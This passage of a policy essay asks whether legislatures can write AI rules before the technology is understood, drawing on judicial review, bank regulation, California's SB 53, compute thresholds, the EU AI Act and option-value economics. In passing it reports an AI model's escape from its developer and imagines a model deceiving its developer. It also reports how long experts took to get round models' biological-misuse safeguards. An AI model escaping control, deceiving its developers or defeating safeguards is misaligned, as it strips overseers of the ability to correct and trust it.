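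The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that a law against endangering people lets an agency act on a significant risk before anyone can prove harm. The court therefore had to decide, from thousands of pages of toxicology and statistics, whether the EPA had assessed that risk reasonably. Judges David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal both voted for the rule but wrote separately because they disagreed about how judges should handle such evidence.

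Bazelon thought judges should not evaluate the technical merits of agency decisions. He wrote that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable". A judge who half understands a study may confidently overturn a sound decision. Bazelon wanted courts to check instead that the agency had published its evidence, listened to critics and explained its reasoning, so that scientists and the public could find any mistakes.

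Leventhal said that courts would be giving up if they reviewed only an agency's procedure. An agency could then hold every required hearing, ignore what it heard and still win in court. He argued that Congress gives agencies broad powers because it expects courts to check that they use them rationally. Judges therefore have to learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency's reasoning is coherent, though they should not choose the best answer themselves.

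The Supreme Court soon limited Bazelon's approach. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a case about nuclear waste, it told judges not to impose procedures beyond those the law required. In 1983 it faulted the government for dropping a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts without an adequate explanation, a form of review close to what Leventhal wanted. But in another nuclear case that year, it told courts to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. American judges now review the substance of technical decisions, but they tend to scrutinize less closely the kind of predictions that matter most for AI.

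A legislature could use either judge's method to examine a subject it finds difficult. A senator who follows Bazelon can ask, without knowing any computer science, whether a company let outsiders test its model, whether the testers could publish bad results and whether anyone answered their criticisms. Leventhal's method takes more work, but a senator would need it to catch a company that followed every step and still drew the wrong conclusion. The Cambridge board used both methods. It asked who would enforce the rules, and it learned enough biology to defend a particular strain of bacteria.

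### Complexity as a tactic

Both judges assumed that the other side was trying to be understood. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues in *Incomprehensible!* (2019) that the law often gives companies reasons to be obscure. Most disclosure rules require a company to hand over information, but few require it to make that information understandable. A company can therefore comply while burying a bad result in a long, difficult document. Her examples include credit agreements, the mortgage investments sold before the 2008 financial crisis, and chemical companies' submissions to regulators. Wagner would make the party that knows more responsible for being understood.

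In a 2010 article, she had described how this works in government rule-making, calling it "information capture". An American agency that proposes a rule must invite public comments and answer the significant ones, or a court may strike the rule down. There is no limit on how much anyone can submit, so a rich company can send thousands of technical pages, any of which could be grounds for a lawsuit if the agency overlooks it. Groups with two or three staff cannot keep up and drop out. Leventhal's style of review makes this worse, because a judge who studies the technical record may well notice a point the agency missed.

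If AI companies were doing this, their comments on AI policy should cite a lot of technical evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for such evidence in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. They began with 13,698 comments and removed the very short ones, copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited. The model found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations in documents that the researchers had marked by hand.

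Businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations, and only private individuals cited less than businesses. Among comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone.

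The finding is evidence against the idea that industry floods regulators with research, but it bears less on Wagner's broader argument, since AI companies may still be overwhelming agencies with other material. The researchers counted citations, and a company can submit many pages of its own test results without citing anything. Because they held length constant, their comparison also leaves out the length of submissions, which is half of Wagner's complaint. They excluded appended reports and other secondary attachments, where extra bulk is most likely to appear, although they checked all 165 submissions with several attachments and found mostly duplicates and supporting material.

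Public comments are also only one way to reach an official. Wagner and two colleagues reported in 2011 that, before the EPA published its proposals for 90 rules on toxic air pollution, industry had more than a hundred times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, the press and congressional testimony. In a single recent year, Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million on lobbying on all issues, including AI, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Transformer adds that where Congress lacks technical knowledge, briefings from the companies supply it.

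### Experts who work for the public

A legislature can reduce its dependence on such briefings by employing people who understand the technology and have nothing to sell. From 1972 to 1995, Congress employed about 140 such people in its Office of Technology Assessment. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats chose the subjects, and the reports set out options without recommending one. In 1983 the office reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress stopped most private employers from using them. Members of Congress could read a summary by people with no stake in the answer instead of becoming experts on lie detectors themselves.

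In 1995, a new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment as part of a drive to cut Congress's own costs. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants the office back. Its critics complained that its studies took too long, often a year or more, which is a serious objection when companies replace their models within months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that now does some of the same work. Neither body was designed to test an AI model before its release.

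Britain set up the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It is part of the government's science department, and its staff run their own experiments on AI models, sometimes before the public can use them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute compared two models released six months apart. Its specialists needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting round the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. A minister who could not explain how either model works can understand from those figures that safeguards had improved a great deal, but that a determined expert could still defeat them within a working day.

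The institute has no power to demand access, so it tests only what companies agree to show it. This gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and a company that expected a bad result could decline to take part. A legislature could fix this by making access compulsory, but competing on salaries would be harder. Transformer points out that many of the people who understand AI best already work for the companies, which offer pay and shares that Congress could not match. Britain did hire senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some experts will accept less money to work for the public.

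Even good staff need direction. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which trains congressional staff in AI policy, told Transformer that people come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI" and have no other instructions. A technical adviser can tell a legislator whether a company's tests were sound, but not how much risk the public should accept.

### A test with planted faults

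An experiment could settle much of the disagreement about non-specialists' competence. Researchers could plant faults in real safety reports from AI companies, such as a test run on a weaker version of the model or a bad result that appears in an appendix but not in the summary. Panels of legislators, some with their usual staff and others with independent technical advisers, would question the people presenting the reports. Panels of specialists would do the same.

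If the advised legislators caught nearly as many faults as the specialists, ignorance in Congress would be a reason to hire advisers rather than to wait. If they caught far fewer, there would be a good case for giving the technical judgements to an expert agency. If the specialists missed most of the faults too, the problem would be the reports or AI itself, and leaving the matter to the industry would not solve it. Planted faults are easier to find than dangers nobody has thought of, so every panel's score would overstate its ability to find such dangers. The experiment could also test Flaherty's claim by comparing legislators who use AI every day with those who, like Pallone, have never tried it.

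## Can workable rules be written before a technology is understood?

Good advisers can help a legislature question a company, but a rule must work for years on people who would gain by evading it, and the officials who enforce it may know no more about the technology than the legislators did. How much they need to know depends on the rule. An inspector can check that a lift has a current safety certificate without understanding cables, but the engineer who issues the certificate must understand them. AI laws contain both kinds of duty, so it helps to ask what someone would have to understand for each one to work.

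### Simple rules for complicated banks

Bank regulators have applied simple and complicated rules to a system that nobody fully understands, and the financial crisis that began in 2007 tested both. The rules concern capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses. The simplest measure, the leverage ratio, is capital divided by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio also divides capital by assets, but counts risky assets for more than safe ones. Basel II let banks calculate the weights with their own models, and a large bank's models could contain several million estimated numbers.

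In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane, a senior official at the Bank of England, and Vasileios Madouros, an economist there, argued that this detail made regulation worse. They pointed out that a dog catches a frisbee without any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. They thought regulators should rely on similarly rough rules wherever nobody can estimate the probabilities, because a model with many parameters and only 20 or 30 years of data will fit accidents of those years as if they were lasting patterns.

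The evidence came from about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis, 37 of them collapsed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratios of those 37 had not differed significantly from those of the survivors, so the measure regulators trusted most gave almost no warning. The 37 banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference.

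The result was reversed among 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed: the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggested that the risks of small banks may be easier to estimate, which would help the more complicated risk-weighted ratio. Alternatively, they suggested, the American banks already had to meet a leverage limit and may have done so while buying riskier assets, since a leverage ratio treats all assets alike.

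If the second explanation is right, banks had gamed the simple rule. Kwak (2012) reported that supporters of simple limits consider them "tougher to game", but some European banks shrink their short-term lending just before the end of each quarter, when they report their figures, and expand it again afterwards. The ECB's *Closing the blinds on banks' window dressing* (2024) found that the quarter-end leverage ratio differed from the quarter's average by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at several banks and by 0.9 at one. The legal minimum is 3 percent. EU legislators responded by making large banks report averages and daily amounts as well, a fix that did not require anyone to understand the banks' trading positions.

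Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) tested a stronger remedy, using several simple measures at once. In a sample of 76 large banks, they flagged any bank that fell short on leverage, on risk-weighted capital or on stable funding. When set to catch more than 80 percent of the failures, this combination raised fewer false alarms than any single measure. They also found leverage to be the better predictor everywhere except North America, the one region that had regulated it before the crisis. That fits the gaming explanation, though regional differences in risk could also account for it.

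For AI, this evidence favours using a few crude measures together over one elaborate calculation by the company, but it does not show that any crude measure would work. Regulators could check the leverage ratio against dozens of failed banks, and they already knew why debt makes a bank fragile. Haldane and Madouros conceded that good rules of thumb come from experience, which AI regulators have very little of.

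### California's two attempts

California tried twice to write rules for the most capable AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost at least $100 million, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported. Before training began, developers would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a later analysis by the California State Assembly. It also called for annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state board.

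Enforcing the ban on release would have required understanding the technology well, because someone would have had to judge, before any harm occurred, how likely a model was to cause a catastrophe and how much risk was reasonable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, because he objected to how it would regulate AI, not because he thought AI too complex to regulate. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He argued against judging a model by its size, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also said that the bill did not account for whether a model was used for critical decisions or sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules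 based on evidence about how AI's abilities were developing.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The law's text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes his earlier point as a formal finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Newsom accepted the threshold he had criticised because the new law required much less of the companies it covered and of the state.

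California's SB 53 regulates AI developers without requiring anyone in government to decide whether a model is safe. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part in them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Enforcing most of this means comparing what a company published with what it did, which a lawyer with access to the records can do.

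SB 53 is easy to enforce partly because it requires little. The plan must cover ten subjects, but a company can comply by setting its danger levels very high and doing nothing until a model reaches them. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. But theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. An escape that injured nobody, like OpenAI's in July 2026, would have to qualify on other grounds, for example because the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deciding whether the deception showed this would take technical judgement, which the rest of the law avoids.

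### What 10^26 operations measures

A company can work out whether it will cross the threshold before it starts training. The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the weights) and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to correct the parameters afterwards. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the line.

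An outsider can check the company's answer against its hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Purchase orders and electricity bills would show whether the company had run that many chips for that long. An official could apply this rule without knowing what the model does.

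For the same reason, the rule can miss a dangerous model. Developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched in two years with an eighth as many, and the rule would not apply to its developer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported results close to those of leading American models on many tests. By the formula above, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. V3 was not shown to be dangerous, but a later model that is dangerous could take just as little computing to train.

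SB 53 also leaves out specialised models. It covers only models that developers train on broad data for general use, so a model built purely for biology falls outside it however much computing went into it. Newsom had seen the same weakness in SB 1047. Models trained mainly on biological sequences might help someone design a pathogen, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^23 operations for them, compared with 10^26 for most models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and SB 53 has no such second threshold.

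The threshold also counts only the computing used to train a model, not the computing used to run it, so the law treats one copy working alone the same as a thousand copies working together.

A regulator can still use the number to decide which companies to look at first, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe or dangerous. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to change the number.

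### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, changed in much the same way as California's bill. The version legislators passed that June would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. It is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and it sets up an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws as closely related frontier safety statutes.

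The federal FRONTIER Act starts from the same place but gives officials harder work to do.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Money threshold for the main duties | Model cost at least $100 million | Revenue above $500 million a year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI |
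| Safety plan | Required before training | Published, with no minimum standard | Published, and must meet a federal minimum |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Every year |
| Power to stop a model | No release if the risk is unreasonable | None | Temporary emergency orders |

The bill's annual audit is the least demanding of the additions, because an auditor checks whether the developer kept to its own plan, much as an accountant checks a company against its stated policies. Writing the federal minimum for those plans is harder. A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write it, and would need to know enough about AI to tell a serious plan from an empty one.

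The largest developers would also have to let a licensed organisation judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgement, like the part of bank regulation that performed worst in 2007, depends on many estimates that nobody can check against experience. An independent assessor has less reason than a bank to choose favourable estimates, but it has even less data.

The bill's boldest power is an emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, it erred on the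 side of caution, as its own policy required. Under the bill, an equally inconclusive result might favour the developer, so officials might find the power hardest to use when they knew least about a model.

The U.S. House bill defines incidents more simply and broadly than SB 53. It counts any loss of control and any theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt, so a company would report an incident before debating how serious it was.

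Its money thresholds also leave a gap, because the main duties apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue figure and the spending figure. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 to build only a superintelligent system, raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling a product. A developer like that could spend billions on a dangerous model and, because it had no revenue, owe only what the smallest frontier developers owe. Those duties are mainly to report incidents and to publish a report when releasing something, so a developer that never released anything would not have to publish one.

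Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A company could demonstrate a shutdown to an inspector without explaining how the model works. But a demonstration in the company's own data centre would not show that the company could shut down a stolen copy, or one that anyone could download. A shutdown ordered after a catastrophe would also come too late to prevent it, though it might stop it from spreading.

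The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, goes furthest. It would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The testing would be worth having simply because it would produce knowledge the government lacks. If officials also used the results to decide which models may be sold, they would have no valid test on which to base the decision.

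### Europe's missing standards

The best evidence for waiting comes from the European Union, which wrote demanding rules and then could not apply them on time. The AI Act of 2024 puts heavy duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and of AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. They must manage risks, use suitable data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but the Act sets no figures for these requirements. It relies instead on technical standards that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to write. A company that follows those standards is presumed to have met the law.

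The European Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which the two bodies missed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and the change became law in July 2026, days before some of those duties would have begun. The duties for systems such as hiring software moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

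The Commission gave the lack of standards, and of related specifications and guidance, as a main reason for the postponement. It also cited member states' delays in appointing the authorities that would enforce the Act, a task that does not require understanding AI. It argued that keeping the original dates under these conditions would raise companies' costs too much. Politics also played a part. The postponement belonged to a package meant to lighten the EU's digital rules, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause.

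The original proposal better shows how much the standards mattered. The duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028 respectively. The final law kept only those deadlines. So the EU thought the standards were worth waiting for, but only until fixed dates, after which it was prepared to apply the duties without them.

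Advocates of waiting can fairly say that the EU should have had the standards before it set the dates. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money early, and those that had not prepared got 16 more months. It is less clear that a poor understanding of AI caused the delay. Standards committees work by consensus and are slow with familiar technologies too. A system that ranks job applicants is also not among the kinds of AI that developers understand least.

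The general-purpose models behind chatbots are much harder to understand, and the duties on their developers began on schedule in August 2025. All developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The FRONTIER Act has no similar way to cover a small but dangerous model.

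No formal standards existed for these duties either. Instead, independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice in less than a year and published it three weeks before the duties began. Under the code, developers define their own levels of acceptable risk and justify them, so it does not depend on an agreed test. Meta refused to sign it, and the Commission could not fine anyone under this part of the Act until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet that the duties make models safer. But they show that a legislature can regulate a poorly understood technology on schedule if it asks developers to explain and report what they do. The delayed duties were the ones that required products to meet an unfinished technical standard.

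### Holding back the states

In the United States, much of the effort to delay AI rules has targeted the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. California's SB 53 became law three months later. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) contrasts that law with the Trump administration's light approach.

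Trump tried again in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them, and it called for a federal law to replace the state ones. SB 53 stayed in force because a president cannot repeal a state law by order.

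Overriding state rules delays regulation only if Congress doesn't replace them with federal ones. The House moratorium came with no federal rules for AI developers, so it would have delayed regulation for a decade. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, but it would impose national ones. Its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. California had already allowed for something like this, since SB 53 lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has approved as equally strict.

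On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six leading AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on superintelligence. AP reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but it weakens the claim that AI is too poorly understood for any rule, because its signatories accepted that an outsider could usefully audit these systems. People still dispute whether the audit should be compulsory and who should set its terms. A skeptic could answer that such a loose promise is easy to sign because nobody has yet worked out what the auditor would check.

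By December 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills described here. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, the day it was introduced, and by mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revised version would add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build new models. Lieu plans to push the AI Kill Switch Act. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, has won a seat in the House and wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that violate them. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Trump can veto any bill they pass.

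### Testing the thresholds

Haldane and Madouros could test their rule because they knew which banks had failed. There is no list of AI catastrophes to check the 10^26 threshold against, but measurements of dangerous abilities could stand in for one. Researchers could run the same tests on the models released since 2023 to measure how much each one helps with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They could then count how many of the most dangerous models each legal threshold would have caught, and how many harmless ones. Following Buckmann and colleagues, they should try the measures in combination as well as singly.

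If some combination of computing power, spending and test scores identified nearly all the dangerous models with few false alarms, legislators would have a workable threshold even if nobody could explain how the models work. If every combination did little better than chance, there would be a good case for delaying any restriction that depends on such a threshold. Incident reporting could begin in either case, provided it covered models above and below the threshold.

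A second experiment would test the FRONTIER Act's hardest requirement, which is to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could give several would-be assessors the same records for one model and ask each to make that judgement separately. Britain's financial regulator did something similar in 2009, when it asked banks to calculate the capital they would hold against the same imaginary portfolio so that it could compare their answers. If the assessors reached opposite conclusions, Congress would be wise to keep the audits and leave that judgement out of the law for now. California could start on the thresholds sooner, since its technology department must deliver its first recommendations by January 1, 2027.

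## Does waiting keep options open or close them?

Running those experiments would take time, and companies would keep releasing models in the meantime. Both camps claim to be keeping options open. Opponents of early rules want to know more before rules bind anyone, while supporters of a pause want to know more before anyone builds a stronger model. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when it is better to wait for more information before acting. Their theory favours delaying whichever step is harder to undo, which may be the rule or the technology.

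### The value of deciding later

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that its owner could develop now or later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much people will one day value the land in its natural state. An owner who waits may learn this before deciding. Anyone who ignores this advantage and compares only average benefits will build too often. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests, and showed that it holds even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

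Option value is what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula that amounts to

option value = E[max(D, N)] − max(E[D], E[N]),

where D is the later benefit of developing, N is the later benefit of not developing, and E means the average weighted by probability. The first term describes someone who learns the truth and then picks the better course. The second describes someone who must pick on the averages alone. The difference is never negative, because the first person could always ignore the news and do what the second does. It is zero if waiting brings no news that could change the decision.

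Option value may still be too small to justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected a critic who had confused option value with the whole net benefit of preserving land. That net benefit can be negative, for instance when development would earn a great deal in its first years, and then the owner should build at once. Arrow and Fisher had made the same point in 1974.

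The same reasoning applies to laws. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the benefits it gives up. A company cannot recover what it spent on complying with a rule that Congress later repeals. Option value favours adopting a rule now if a government can easily drop it but nobody can recall the technology, and favours waiting if the law would be permanent and the technology easy to withdraw. A sunset clause or an emergency order that lapses after 45 days therefore strengthens the case for acting early. A pause is harder to classify because a government can lift it at any time but cannot recover the lost months, which a foreign rival might use to take a lasting lead.

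### A worked example

Suppose a new technology yields benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. It has a 0.05 probability of being dangerous, in which case using it in the second period causes a loss of 300. Benefits and losses in the second period count as much as those in the first.

If the government can withdraw the technology once first-period experience shows it is dangerous, it should deploy at once. Deployment yields 10 in the first period and, with probability 0.95, another 10 in the second, for an expected value of 19.5. Checking beforehand would waste money. Even a check that cost 1 and caught half the dangerous cases would lower the value to 18.25, since the government could have withdrawn the technology in those cases anyway.

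The ranking changes if deployment is permanent.

| Choice when deployment is permanent | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy at once | 10 + 10 − 0.05 × 300 | 5 |
| Halt for one period and learn the truth | 0.95 × 10 | 9.5 |
| Halt for one period and learn nothing | Deploying afterwards is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so never deploy | 0 |
| Check first, at a cost of 1, and catch half the dangerous cases | 0.95 × 20 + 0.025 × (20 − 300) − 1 | 11 |

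A planner who ignored the chance to learn during the halt would value the halt at 0 and choose to deploy, which is worth 5. If the halt reveals the truth, it is worth 9.5, all of which is option value. If it reveals nothing, the planner was right to deploy.

The check does better than the informative halt even though it misses half the dangers. A safe technology that passes starts work a period earlier, which adds 9.5 on average, while the missed dangers subtract 7 and the check itself subtracts 1.

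In the example so far, the check has never blocked a safe technology. If it instead permanently blocks a fraction f of safe technologies, society loses 20 for each one, and the value of checking falls to 11 − 19f. Checking is then worse than the informative halt once f passes about 8 percent, and worse than immediate deployment once f passes about 32 percent. If the government learned after one period that a blocked technology was safe and lifted the block, society would lose only 10, and the two limits would double to about 16 and 63 percent. A right of appeal can therefore make a fairly inaccurate check worth having.

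The results also depend on the probability of danger. Below about 3.4 percent, immediate deployment is better than even the informative halt. The check is worth doing down to about 0.7 percent, provided it raises no false alarms. There is a separate question, about the credibility of warnings, of how far to trust arithmetic on very small probabilities of very large losses.

### When better science is coming

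The choices in the example are all or nothing, but *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies a good that people can consume in any amount and that may do damage later. Scientists gradually learn how severe the damage will be. The prospect of better information can be a reason to consume less until the scientists report, but it can also be a reason to consume more, because people who will soon know how to respond have less to fear from the future.

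Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of learning justifies more precaution now only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly they save when their future becomes riskier. In the formula for preferences that economists use most, both depend on one number, γ. At consumption c, risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Economists often take γ to be 1 or higher, in which case the prospect of learning gives no reason for extra care today and may give a reason for less.

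*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the older theory holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time. Such people have a high γ in the same formula, so the two results agree.

These findings apply more to how quickly a country should expand its use of AI, which it can do gradually, than to a single irreversible release, which is closer to the Paris road. Still, they show that expecting scientists to know more soon is not enough to support either side.

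### Learning from the passage of time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy adopting a technology such as generative AI. Each industry can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and it does more harm if it has become more powerful by then. If disaster strikes, some of the industries using it cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it was clear that they harmed learning.

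Society in this model learns only by watching the years pass. If the initial probability of a disaster is μ₀ and a disaster, should there be one, arrives at a rate λ per year, then after t quiet years the probability has fallen to

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of a disaster (μ₀) at 20 percent and its arrival rate (λ) at 0.05 per year, so a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability that one is coming then falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40.

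The best policy is to begin with the industries where a disaster would do least harm and to speed up as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60. A better technology thus deserves a slower start, because the harm from a disaster grows with its power. The long-run gains are also so large that a few years' delay takes little away from them. (When the possible harm is smaller than the output the technology produces, faster improvement does speed up adoption.)

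Private companies would adopt the technology too early, since they bear only part of the harm. They may also start in the wrong industries, because a use that damages society, such as spreading disinformation on social media, can be profitable. The model therefore supports taxing each industry according to the harm it might do to others. A simpler remedy is to bar the most dangerous industries from adopting the technology until a set date and let the rest adopt it freely.

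The figures of 40 and 60 years are only illustrations. Acemoglu and Lensman took a 10 percent estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubled it, assumed that half the industries would be unable to switch back, and set the harm at one to five times an industry's output. They also assumed that people learn equally fast whatever the level of adoption, so a country that banned AI for 20 years would learn as much about its dangers as one that used it everywhere. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

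### Learning from use

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) made the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. His main model has two periods, and harm comes to light only through use. If a third of the economy uses AI in the first period and AI is harmful, there is a one-in-three chance that anyone finds out before the second period.

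When adoption is reversible, this is a reason to adopt faster. Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. Full adoption reveals the truth and is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, a government that could learn nothing from using AI would adopt it only if μ were below 33 percent. A government that learns from use should adopt it if μ is below about 49 percent. When μ is between those thresholds, it accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether it can safely continue.

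Gans also worked out the effect of learning in the other cases, including "lab learning", where researchers can discover the harm without anyone adopting the technology. A government is optimistic here if it would adopt AI even with no prospect of learning more.

| How the government learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
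| In the lab | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists don't change |

The advice to go slowly thus comes mainly from irreversibility, while the advice to speed up requires that people learn from use.

Fisher and Hanemann considered this problem in 1985, using the example of oil. A company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study a forest's plants for medicinal uses without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought that knowledge about environmental harm usually came from research. They also wanted to know how much development it takes to learn something that people can learn only by developing.

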